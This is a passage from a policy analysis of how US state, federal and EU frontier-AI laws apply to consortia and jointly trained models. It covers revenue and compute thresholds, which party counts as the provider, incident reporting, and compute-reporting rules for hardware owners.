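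The company would list all five firms, since each owns 20 per cent. If 25 firms each owned 4 per cent, it would list none. An association without shares might have no owners to list. Consortia with many members would therefore disclose the least about who is behind them, even though outsiders would find their structure hardest to work out.

The office also learns who owns a developer only after the developer accepts that it is large, because only large developers have to file. If the company in the example concludes that it has no affiliates, it files nothing, and the office doesn't receive the ownership list that might have led the office to disagree. A smaller problem is that the daily penalty applies to any person who operates a "large frontier model" without a statement, but the New York State Legislature defined only "large frontier developer." A group that disputes its status could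 argue about that too.

### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, which is already in force, has the same two steps as New York's act. The definitions that CounselStack reproduces match New York's on the compute threshold, the revenue threshold and the meaning of "affiliate", but they don't define "person". A court could take a meaning from elsewhere in California law, but a regulator who wanted to treat five shareholders as one developer would have weaker text to rely on than in New York. SB 53 as enacted in 2025 also has no ownership registration like the one in section 1428.

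Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 into law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, uses the same revenue test as New York and also includes groups acting in concert in its definition of a person. The five-firm example should therefore have the same result in both states. The company alone is a frontier developer but not a large one, and the five together are large if they count as a group.

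Registration in Illinois starts on 1 January 2027. It closely follows New York's, including the listing of 5 per cent owners and the penalty of 1,000 dollars a day, but developers must renew every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the safety framework and outside audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028. The yearly audit is the main requirement that the other two states' laws lack.

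For a joint project, the auditor's independence depends on who counts as the developer. The engrossed text bars an audit firm if it has a financial interest in the large frontier developer, or if the developer has one in it. If the developer is the group of five, an audit firm partly owned by one of the members is barred. If the developer is only the company, that firm might still qualify, because the stake belongs to a shareholder, not the company. The audit duty has the same gap as the other heavy duties, since it applies only to large developers, as do the penalties in the engrossed text.

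Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three state laws as so similar that together they set a national standard in practice. That is fair for a company such as OpenAI or Google, whose own revenue is high enough to meet the threshold in any of them. For a consortium, the definition missing from California's law could determine whether that law applies.

### The FRONTIER Act's tests

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, uses the same compute threshold as the state laws but applies it to an "entity" operating in interstate or foreign commerce. The bill doesn't define "entity", and its developer definitions contain nothing about groups acting in concert. The company in the example is plainly an entity. Five firms linked only by a contract might not be one, and if each did a fifth of the training, each would again be below the threshold.

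The bill has no exemption for universities, consortia or public computing pools. Its exclusions are narrower. For example, lawful federal government activity doesn't count as a catastrophic risk, and giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment.

An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act would have exempted the company. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes that version, a June 2026 draft that covered even ordinary frontier developers only if they and their affiliates had more than $50 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act has no revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, and must report incidents. A violation can cost up to $1 million a day, whatever the developer's size. The federal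 bill is therefore much more enforceable than the state laws against a developer that is small or only looks small.

The company does not qualify for the "large" tier, which requires both 1 billion dollars in spending and 50 million dollars in revenue over the same 36 months. It exceeds the spending threshold by 200 million dollars but has no revenue. The revenue threshold averages less than 17 million dollars a year, far below the figure in the state laws.

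The company's accounting could change that result, because the bill doesn't define "gross revenues" either. Money that shareholders pay for new shares is not normally revenue. If the five firms instead paid the same 1.2 billion dollars as fees for research or for access to the model, the money normally would be revenue, and the company would easily meet both tests. The state laws might still not cover it, because the fees would average 400 million dollars a year over three years, below the states' 500 million threshold unless the payments were concentrated in one year. Lawyers could choose between shares and fees without changing the model or its risks.

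Even with fees, the company would count as large for only part of its life. The bill applies the test on the first day of each month to the previous 36 months. If the company spends evenly, at about 33 million dollars a month, it reaches a billion after two and a half years. If it stops spending at the end of the third year, its 36-month total falls below a billion a little over six months later. The company would then return to the ordinary tier, even though the firms might still use the model every day. If the company spent more heavily at the start, the duties would begin and end sooner.

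The firms could avoid the bill's spending test from the outset by paying for computing power separately. The bill counts amounts that a developer and its affiliates have "paid or incurred". If each firm bought its own share of the computing power and lent it to the project, each would have spent 240 million dollars on the run and the company almost nothing.

The state definitions of "affiliate" cover control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries", but the US House of Representatives text covers only control through an intermediary. Read literally, the House text makes a parent an affiliate if it owns a developer through a holding company, but not if it owns the developer outright. This is probably a drafting mistake, and a court might well interpret the definition to include direct control. If courts applied it literally, though, any rich company could keep its own revenue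 and spending out of the test by owning its AI subsidiary directly. The five firms are unaffected because none of them controls the company, directly or indirectly.

If a later version treated the five as one developer, their combined revenue over 36 months would be 6 billion dollars, above the 5 billion needed for the "very large" tier. But that tier also requires 10 billion dollars of AI spending, so the group would be only "large" unless its members spent enough on AI elsewhere to reach that threshold.

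The federal bill also requires a large developer to register. The registration statement is almost the same as New York's, including the 5 per cent rule for owners, but the penalty is $10,000 a day.

The bill uses the idea of acting in concert only in its rules on emergency orders to stop work on a model. Such an order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts in concert with them in the activity it forbids. The five firms therefore couldn't continue the suspended work just because the order named only their company. Unless it provides otherwise, an order also covers versions of the model made by fine-tuning it or merging it with another, and new models trained in substantial part on its outputs. Each violation can cost up to 10 million dollars a day, and a wilful one can lead to ten years in prison. The bill doesn't, however,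 count the members of a group together when deciding who must prepare for an emergency.

Officials could do little to correct this, because the bill would let them raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation but not lower them. They would review the thresholds at least every two years, and only to decide whether to raise them. If groups with spending but no revenue became common, Congress would have to change the revenue test itself.

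The sponsors may not see any of this as a defect. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, as saying that the bill focuses on only a "handful of companies". He didn't have a new consortium in mind, and a court that gave weight to his words would have a reason to read the definitions narrowly.

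### Revenue or spending

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has proposed coverage rules that seem to help a regulator more in the five-firm case. Its June framework (Anthropic, 2026) covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the other texts, if they also pass one of two money tests. Their yearly revenue from AI must exceed $500 million, or their yearly spending on AI research and development must exceed $1 billion. A developer that sells nothing can therefore be covered because of its spending.

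Anthropic's framework would still not cover the company in the example, which spends 400 million dollars a year. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is 1 billion dollars over three years, but Anthropic's is 1 billion in one year. The company would meet Anthropic's spending threshold only if more than 1 billion of its 1.2 billion fell in a single year. Adding up the five firms' revenue might not bring them under the framework either, since only revenue from AI counts. The group would pass the 500 million dollar threshold if more than a quarter of its members' sales came from AI. The framework doesn't mention affiliates or groups, so it is unclear whether an official should add the firms together. Anthropic would have an agency review the criteria at least once a year and, unlike the FRONTIER Act, doesn't limit the changes to increases.

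Anthropic later turned the framework into a draft federal bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's note from November, bases its account of the coverage test on the framework, so the bill's wording could differ. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a company spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's compute threshold is lower than that act's, but its money thresholds are mostly higher, so the comparison on coverage alone is mixed.

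A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make deployment depend on federal testing. It would apply to any developer whose system took more than 10^26 operations to train, as Biometric Update reported. The developer would have to hand over its code, training data and weights on request. Officials wouldn't need to know who owns the developer or what it earns, so a group wouldn't be exempt merely because it has no sales. They would still have to identify the developer when five firms are linked only by a contract.

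The table applies each test to the example, assuming that the firms pay for shares rather than services and that the company spends evenly over the three years.

| Law or proposal | Test for the heavier duties | The company alone | The five firms as one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 operations, and over $500 million revenue last year with affiliates | Not large | Large, with $2 billion |
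| California, SB 53 | Same | Not large | Large only if "person" includes such a group |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Not large | Large, with $2 billion |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations, over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months, with affiliates | Not large | No rule for adding the firms together |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 operations, and over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion AI spending a year | Not covered | No rule for adding the firms together |
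| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Over 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered, if the group counts as the developer |

The company is outside the heavier tier in every row that has a money test. A larger training run wouldn't change this, because the company would still have no revenue and no controlling owner if the firms spent the same money on a run of 10^27 operations.

### State of play in December 2026, and the risk of pre-emption

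None of the federal proposals is law. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. A new Congress meets in January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

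Anthropic's draft is at an earlier stage. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Anthony Cimino, who heads the company's federal affairs team and wrote that Anthropic had shared the text with a small number of congressional offices. Cimino also promised changes to the part that would override state laws. In November, Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft.

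Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported in September that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating legislation that could require AI developers to take reasonable precautions and government auditors to test their products. The article gives no test for which developers would be covered. President Trump suggested at the time that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

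If the FRONTIER Act passed as introduced, it could reduce a group's duties. Its pre-emption clause would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. For this purpose, a developer is any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, whatever its size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause targets the California, New York and Illinois acts. The clause's wording is probably broad enough to cover those acts' registration rules too.

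Suppose New York's office had decided that the five firms were a group and therefore a large developer. Once the federal act displaced New York's, the state could no longer demand a safety framework or an ownership statement. The company would fall under the ordinary federal tier, which would require it to report incidents and, if it deployed the model, to provide a transparency report. Nobody could require it to have a safety plan, though it would face real fines for breaking the federal rules, which is more than New York threatens for a small developer.

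The new version of the bill that Trahan is preparing might avoid this. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that it would override only less stringent state laws. Someone would then have to decide which law is stricter, which depends on the developer. A single company with $60 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years is large under the federal bill but not under New York's act. The five firms are not large under the federal bill, but they are under New York's act if they count as one group.

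## Who answers for a model that several organisations trained?

The EU's AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the model's provider, regardless of the provider's revenue or ownership. A consortium without customers therefore can't avoid these duties by having no income, as it might in New York. Its members have to work out which of them is the provider, or whether they all share that role. Any law that requires "the developer" to report an accident or switch off a model raises the same problem, which legislators can solve in several ways.

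### The provider in EU law

The AI Act defines a provider as a person, public authority, agency or "other body" that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The term "other body" seems broad enough to include a consortium that has never formed a company. A provider may charge for the model or give it away. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

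Paragraph 51 of the guidelines covers a consortium that has different people or organisations develop a model for it and then places the model on the market. In the Commission's view, "usually the coordinator of the collaborative or the consortium is the provider", but "the collaborative or the consortium might be the provider" instead. The Commission says officials must assess each case separately but doesn't list the facts they should consider.

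Charles University leads OpenEuroLLM, so it is the obvious candidate for provider of Prelude 9B, if the model's training passed 10^23 operations. But the act's definition of a provider depends on whose name is on the model, and Prelude carries the consortium's name. A regulator looking for an organisation with an address and a budget would probably choose the university. The other members might welcome that, but the university could still ask them to share the cost of a fine.

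Two of the European Commission's other examples limit how far a group can pass the role of provider to someone else. If a group hires a laboratory to build a model and markets the result itself, the group is the provider. If it uploads the model to a public repository, the group is still the provider, not the repository.

A group outside Europe has more options because it can clearly and unequivocally exclude the EU market when it hands the model over. If one member then builds the model into a product it sells in Germany, that member becomes the model's provider and answers for the whole model, even if it did only a fifth of the training.

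The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They appear to be current. Their official page dates them to 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's note, dates guidelines on this subject to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but it describes the content of the 2025 text.

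### Adding up the operations

A provider has heavier duties if its model poses "systemic risk", meaning that the model is among the most advanced and could do serious harm across the EU. The act presumes that a model poses this risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights and hardware against attack.

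The EU counts all the compute used to train a model, regardless of how many organisations supplied it. Consortium members therefore can't stay below the EU threshold by dividing a training run among themselves, as they might in the United States. The European Commission also counts the training behind any weights that a developer merges or averages into the model. If five members each train a version with 3 × 10^24 operations and average the weights, the combined model counts as having used 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold even though each member's own training was well below it.

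The provider should generally count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. That includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data, which Ball and Ramakrishnan had thought uncertain. If a member generated 100 samples and kept the best ten, the operations behind all 100 count, unless the data are publicly accessible. The coordinator would therefore need figures even from members that never handled the model's weights. It can leave out testing, exploratory research that only informed the researchers, and calculations that a program repeats to save memory.

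It can also leave out the training of the parent model in distillation, where a small model learns to imitate a larger one. This leaves a gap for groups. Suppose a member distils a joint model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations into a smaller one, using 5 × 10^24 operations of its own. The small model may have much of the large one's ability, yet it stays below the threshold for presuming systemic risk. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model, but only after finding out what it can do. If the original provider did the distilling, officials could argue that the small model is a later stage of the same model, because the guidelines treat everything a provider does after pretraining as part of one lifecycle.

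A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute or learning that it will. Since developers book their machines in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pretraining starts. In the notification, the provider gives the figure to two significant digits and explains the calculation. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the total.

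EUROPA may need this rule soon, because the consortium's allotment of public computing comes to about 10^25 operations. The Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent, so the actual total could be almost 1.2 × 10^25 when a good-faith estimate is 9 × 10^24. Domyn, which leads the consortium, would presumably have to keep the count.

A provider can argue in its notification that its model does not match the most advanced models and so poses no systemic risk. Many joint projects would have a good case, since they tend to reach a fixed threshold years after the leading companies. The provider has to supply evidence, such as test results, and its duties continue while the European Commission decides. It can't rely on its safety measures, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce.

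### When a member fine-tunes the joint model

Someone who modifies another provider's model can become a provider too. The European Commission's indicative threshold is one third of the computing used to train the original. For further training of the same model, that means roughly a third as many tokens as the original training used. An outsider fine-tuning Covenant-72B would have needed a run about 25 times longer than the developers' own to become a provider.

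If a joint model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, a third of that is 6.7 × 10^25. A member could use the group's 10,000 GB300 chips for ten weeks without reaching that amount, but it would by then have used more than six times the compute at which a new model is presumed dangerous.

If a modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines set its limit at a third of the legal threshold. For a systemic-risk model that is 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the limit for a member who knows the true total. Members therefore have a reason to make the coordinator share its figures. A modifier that exceeds the limit for an ordinary model has to document only its own changes and data. For a systemic-risk model, it takes on the full set of duties and must itself notify the Commission.

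All this assumes that the member is separate from the provider. The one-third rule applies to "downstream" actors, who are distinct from the original provider and don't act on its behalf. If the coordinator is the provider, a member that fine-tunes the model for its own business is probably downstream. If the whole consortium is the provider, the member's work may count as the provider's, in which case the consortium would have to reassess the risks after every substantial change, however small the training run. In a footnote, the European Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made a modification, but that doesn't help much when every member has a copy.

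The guidelines don't cover a series of modifications either. Suppose five members fine-tune the model in turn, each using a fifth as much computing as the original training. By the end the total has doubled, but no single modification has used more than a third of the original amount.

A compute test also misses small changes with large effects, such as the fine-tuning on insecure code that made a model give murderous advice. The Commission's underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third compute threshold is only an indication of that. Officials could therefore treat a member as a provider after a short but dangerous run, provided they learned that the run had taken place.

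### The five firms in Europe

EU rules would cover the company in the five-firm example regardless of who owns it. Its training run uses twenty times the compute that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. If supplying the model to the firms counts as placing it on the EU market, the company is the provider of a systemic-risk model and should have notified the Commission before training began. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU.

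Under the EU's rules, the result changes little if the five firms don't form a company. Training the model still takes the same number of operations, and the provider would be either the firm that coordinates the work or the five together. In New York, the firms might avoid the heavier duties by dividing the training run, or because their company earns nothing. The EU's rules depend on the model and who brings it to market, while New York's also depend on the wealth of the developer and whoever controls it.

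The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company without sales could owe at most 15 million euros, less than 2 per cent of what this one spent on training. Three per cent of the five firms' combined revenue would be 60 million dollars. The guidelines don't address whether officials may count shareholders' turnover, so members who want to limit a fine still have a reason to hold the model through a separate company. The Commission can also ask a provider to recall a model from the market, regardless of the provider's turnover.

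### What changed in the summer of 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July. Its best-known change delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those companies use in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change the starting date for model providers' duties, which was 2 August 2025.

A less noticed change makes supervision of a product depend partly on who owns its developer. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, is now also the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose developer belongs to the same "undertaking" as the model's provider. EU competition law uses that word for a single economic unit, such as a parent company and the subsidiaries it controls. A firm with a 20 per cent stake and no control would not normally form one undertaking with the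 company that trained the model. National authorities would therefore supervise the products that each of the five firms built on the joint model, while the AI Office supervised the model itself. If one firm raised its stake to 60 per cent, the AI Office would probably take over supervision of its products.

The Commission gained the power to enforce model providers' duties, with fines, on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and reports that one set of letters went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and that another asked about safety and security.

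Joint projects could receive such letters, since even a free, open model trained with more than 10^23 operations needs a copyright policy and a published summary of its training data. A consortium that has not settled who its provider is would have to decide who should reply before it could start answering the questions.

### Four ways to divide the duties

The consortium member that knows enough to report an accident may not be the one with the control needed to stop the model. The table compares four ways of assigning these two tasks.

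| Arrangement | Who reports an incident | Who can stop the model | If there is no coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named lead member | The lead | The lead, for anything it runs itself | Nobody to name |
| Joint entity | The entity | Its board, if the entity controls the copies | No entity |
| Joint responsibility with a written split | The member named in the split, with the others as backup | Each member for its own copy, or one that all have authorised | No agreement, and perhaps no known members |
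| Duties by role | Whoever trains, hosts or releases the affected copy | Each of them, for its own part | Still works for those whom officials can find |

**A named lead** is the EU's usual solution and the cheapest to run. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* direct the provider, or its representative, to submit both notifications and incident reports. The AI Office regards the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident, so the lead must report one even when the weights are stolen from another member. The lead can do so only if that member tells it. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report, all of which could pass before a member mentions a break-in. A consortium agreement should therefore set a shorter deadline for members to tell the lead, perhaps 24 hours.

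The lead has to report on the model but has only limited power to stop it. It can close its own website and end its own training run, but it can't delete a copy on another member's server, so the agreement would have to oblige members to obey an order to halt. A group might also choose the member with the least to lose as its lead, so a regulator should be able to reject a lead that lacks the money or staff for the job.

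A lead might organise the work along the lines of the EU's voluntary code of practice for model providers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a provider must assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The code places these tasks inside one provider, but a consortium could spread them among its members. It would make sense to give the assurance task to a member that did none of the training.

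**A joint entity**, such as the company in the five-firm example or a cooperative, continues to exist when members leave and can sign contracts, hire safety staff and receive an order. It files the reports. Its board can switch the model off in minutes if the entity runs the model and members only send it requests, but if each firm holds the weights, the board can only instruct the firms to switch it off.

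If an entity's major decisions need every shareholder's approval, one firm that depends on the model could veto suspending it. A safer rule would let any one director order a temporary halt and require a majority to lift it. The entity may also be unable to pay a large penalty, because its members can take the benefits in kind and leave it with almost no money.

Joint responsibility already exists in the EU's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It puts most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Under Article 26, two or more organisations that decide this together are joint controllers. They must agree openly on who does what and make the essence of their agreement available to the people whose data they hold. Those people can exercise their rights against any of the controllers, regardless of the agreement. Under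 Article 82, each controller responsible for harm owes the victim full compensation and can then recover the others' shares from them.

The Court of Justice has applied the idea of joint control broadly, but with limits. In 2018 it held that an organisation with a Facebook fan page was a joint controller with Facebook, though the two need not be equally responsible. In 2019 it held that an online clothes shop with Facebook's "Like" button on its site shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards.

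Applied to AI, this would make members jointly responsible for the stages they had decided on together. A member that helped plan the pretraining would answer for it, but not for another member's private fine-tuning. A written agreement dividing the members' responsibilities would name who reports an incident. If that member failed to report, the regulator could turn to any of the others only if the AI law said so, because Article 26 lets only the people whose data are involved choose which member to turn to. The agreement could also authorise one member to order a halt.

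The main objection is the cost to small members. A university that contributed a dataset might owe the whole penalty for a billion-dollar project and then have to sue its partners to get the money back. Some universities would refuse to join on those terms. A legislator could cap each member's share, or make the others liable only after the named member had failed to act. The second option seems better because a cap would weaken the pressure on members to watch each other.

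If rules assign **duties by role**, nobody has to decide who belongs to the group, and each duty goes to someone with the facts and controls to carry it out. Whoever trains the model reports any dangerous capability found during training and can halt the run. Whoever hosts it reports a theft and can cut off the machines. Whoever releases it reports misuse by the public and can withdraw access.

But some risks appear only when someone puts the facts together. A trainer may know that a model can write attack software, and a host may notice strange traffic, but neither knows both facts. A member that supplies only money or data has no role and so no duty, even if it chose the project's aims. Duties assigned by role therefore work better for stopping a model than for assessing its risks. For a consortium with a signed agreement, the most workable arrangement is to name one member to lead reporting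 and risk assessment, hold the other members liable if it fails, and require everyone who holds a copy of the model to obey a halt order.

### A network with nobody in charge

That combination needs an agreement, and a training network on the internet may not have one. For Covenant-72B, EU officials could at least have considered the validator's operator and Covenant AI, which released the model, as possible providers. If 20 peers had instead shared the validator's work, known each other only by account names and each kept a copy of the weights, there would have been no lead and no entity. The peers could hardly have agreed on a split of duties, and it is doubtful that people who merely run the same software decide anything jointly.

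A US court has dealt with a similar group. In 2021 the company bZeroX handed control of its online trading software to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), later renamed Ooki DAO, in which holders of digital tokens vote on how to run the software. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, alleged that a founder had presented the change as a way to put the business beyond regulators' reach. In September 2022 the agency settled with the company and its two founders, and sued the DAO in a federal court in California for running an unregistered trading business.

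The DAO had no office, so the agency served the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. Industry groups objected that a DAO was not a body anyone could sue, and that the agency should have pursued identifiable members. At the judge's direction, the agency also served the two founders as token holders. In December 2022 the judge, William Orrick, ruled that the agency had given proper notice and could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, which in California is a group of people who join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose. Nobody appeared in court to defend the DAO, and in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment, with a penalty of 643,542 dollars and an order to shut down the website.

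The Ooki case settled that a group can't escape a lawsuit in that court merely because it never incorporated, and that a regulator can deliver the papers online. Because New York's definition of a "person" includes associations, an official there could cite the case to argue that a training network is one developer and that its members' computing should be added together. The argument would be harder to make under the FRONTIER Act, which leaves "entity" undefined. Even in New York, the network would avoid the heavier duties unless it had enough revenue.

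The ruling did not settle who the members were or whether they owed the penalty themselves. The agency argued that token holders joined the association by voting, but one of its own commissioners dissented from that approach. No defendant appeared in court, so the theory was not fully tested, and a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts. In 2023, in a separate case over a theft from users of the same trading software, a federal judge in San Diego let the users proceed with a claim that token holders were partners and therefore personally liable for the group's debts. The judge did not decide whether the claim was correct.

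It is also unclear whether the peers in a training run resemble Ooki's token holders. The DAO had votes, a forum and a treasury, and its members made business decisions. A network whose token holders vote on what to train next would closely resemble it. Peers who only install a program, contribute their chips and collect a payment are more like suppliers, and a court might find that they share no purpose beyond the payment.

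A court order would also work less well against a network of peers sharing a model. Ooki's customers mostly reached its trading software through a website, which the judge could order closed, although the programs on the blockchain could keep running. Twenty copies of a model on 20 private machines have no such website to close. A judgment against the network might lead to a fine, but to stop the model, officials would have to find each peer or the companies that rent out the machines.

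Legislators could at least decide in advance who must report incidents. The law could put the duty on whoever operates the part of the system that selects contributions, until the participants name somebody else. For Covenant-72B, that would have been the validator's operator. If the participants shared the selection work, every peer with a full copy of the model would have to report any theft or loss of control it knew about. The regulator might receive 20 reports of the same incident, but that would be easier to deal with than receiving no report.

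## Should the owner of shared hardware report, or only those who train on it?

The AI laws of New York, California, Illinois and the EU place duties on whoever develops a model or brings it to market. The owner of the hardware usually has none, although it knows where the chips are, who used them and for how long. In 2024 the US government proposed two sets of rules to collect such information, both based on a 2023 executive order, but neither is in force. A newer rule took effect in November 2026, but it applies only when the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in certain countries.

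A duty to report hardware lets officials know what somebody could train and where they would have to go to stop it. It applies even if the machine is used only to simulate weather all year. A duty to report training lets them know what somebody has trained or is about to train. A single company can provide both kinds of information from its own files, but in a pool the information may be split among organisations that have never shared it with each other.

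### The 2023 order

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set separate reporting duties for model developers and hardware owners. Section 4.2 required companies developing powerful general-purpose models to tell the government about their training plans, who owned and held the weights, and the results of safety tests (Federal Register, 2023). It also required any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. A university consortium with a big enough machine would have had to report it even if the consortium never trained a model of its own.

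Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

With 16-bit numbers, it takes about 100,000 H100s at peak speed to reach the threshold. The newer GB300 peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15, so 40,000 would be enough. But chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and the order didn't specify which kind to count, as Data Center Dynamics noted in *Biden AI executive order*. With 8-bit numbers, 20,000 GB300s would be enough, and with 4-bit numbers, fewer than 7,000. An owner of 10,000 GB300s could therefore have been well below the threshold or well above it.

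The threshold for clusters was also high compared with the one for models. A cluster of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40 per cent of its peak, performs 10^26 operations in 29 days. Europe's JUPITER has about a quarter of that speed but could still train a model past 10^26 operations in six months. If an American machine of JUPITER's size had been used this way, whoever trained the model would have had to report, but the machine's owner would not.

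### The 2024 reporting rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, proposed a permanent version in September 2024. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the reference to a single data centre. Several buildings with very fast links between them could then have counted as one cluster, though volunteers' computers on home internet connections still could not.

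An owner would have emailed BIS each quarter about any cluster it planned to acquire or develop in the next six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer the agency's questions. BIS defined a company to include "any other organized group of persons", and gave academic institutions and research centres as examples. That wording would have covered most consortia, though BIS thought that at most 15 companies, all rich technology firms, exceeded the thresholds at the time.

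BIS's proposal listed the topics its questions had to address, and nearly all of them concerned how the company trained its models, who held the weights and how the models did in safety tests. An operator that only supplies computing time could have answered little of this. The list omitted the cluster's location and computing power, which the order specifically required companies to report, although BIS was free to add questions.

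The rule never took effect. Ansari dates the order's revocation to January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the proposal as not finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). BIS had already collected one round of answers through a compulsory survey of AI developers in January 2024.

### Know your customer

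In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed, partly under the same executive order, that cloud companies identify their customers, as banks must before opening an account (Federal Register, 2024). Each US provider would have had to collect every customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreigners who ultimately owned the account, keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used, and make its foreign resellers run the same checks. Commerce could have inspected a provider's written procedures.

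The identification requirement would have applied to accounts of any size, but the requirement to report AI training would have applied only to large models. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a provider would have had to file a report whenever it knew of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Knowledge included wilful blindness. The executive order had provisionally set the threshold for such models at more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the order's three conditions.

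Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported the identity checks but urged BIS to delay the reporting requirement for AI training until allied countries adopted matching rules, because a foreign customer could otherwise rent chips from a provider in another country. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists BIS's proposal, too, as never finalised.

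Policy researchers have suggested lighter versions that apply only to very large users, foreign or domestic. Toner and Fist proposed that such users also state how they plan to use the computing power. Ansari describes a scheme by Egan and Heim in which the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Providers could start quickly because they already record chip-hours, chip types and network use for billing.

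A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. The number of chip-hours it takes to reach a legal threshold depends on how efficiently the chips run. At full theoretical speed with 16-bit numbers, an H100 would need about 28 million hours to reach a threshold of 10^26 operations. At a more realistic 40 per cent of that speed, it would need 69 million. A host can therefore be sure that a 16-bit job of 20 million H100-hours is below the threshold, but for a job of 50 million it would have to ask the user how efficiently the chips ran.

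### The diffusion rule and its replacement

BIS took a different approach in January 2025 with the AI diffusion rule, which regulated the sale of chips. The rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the general compliance date. According to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), the licensing terms depended on the destination, the quantity of computing power and the security measures the recipient agreed to. But orders of up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips a year needed no licence in most countries, and data centre companies headquartered in the United States or a close ally could get easier terms.

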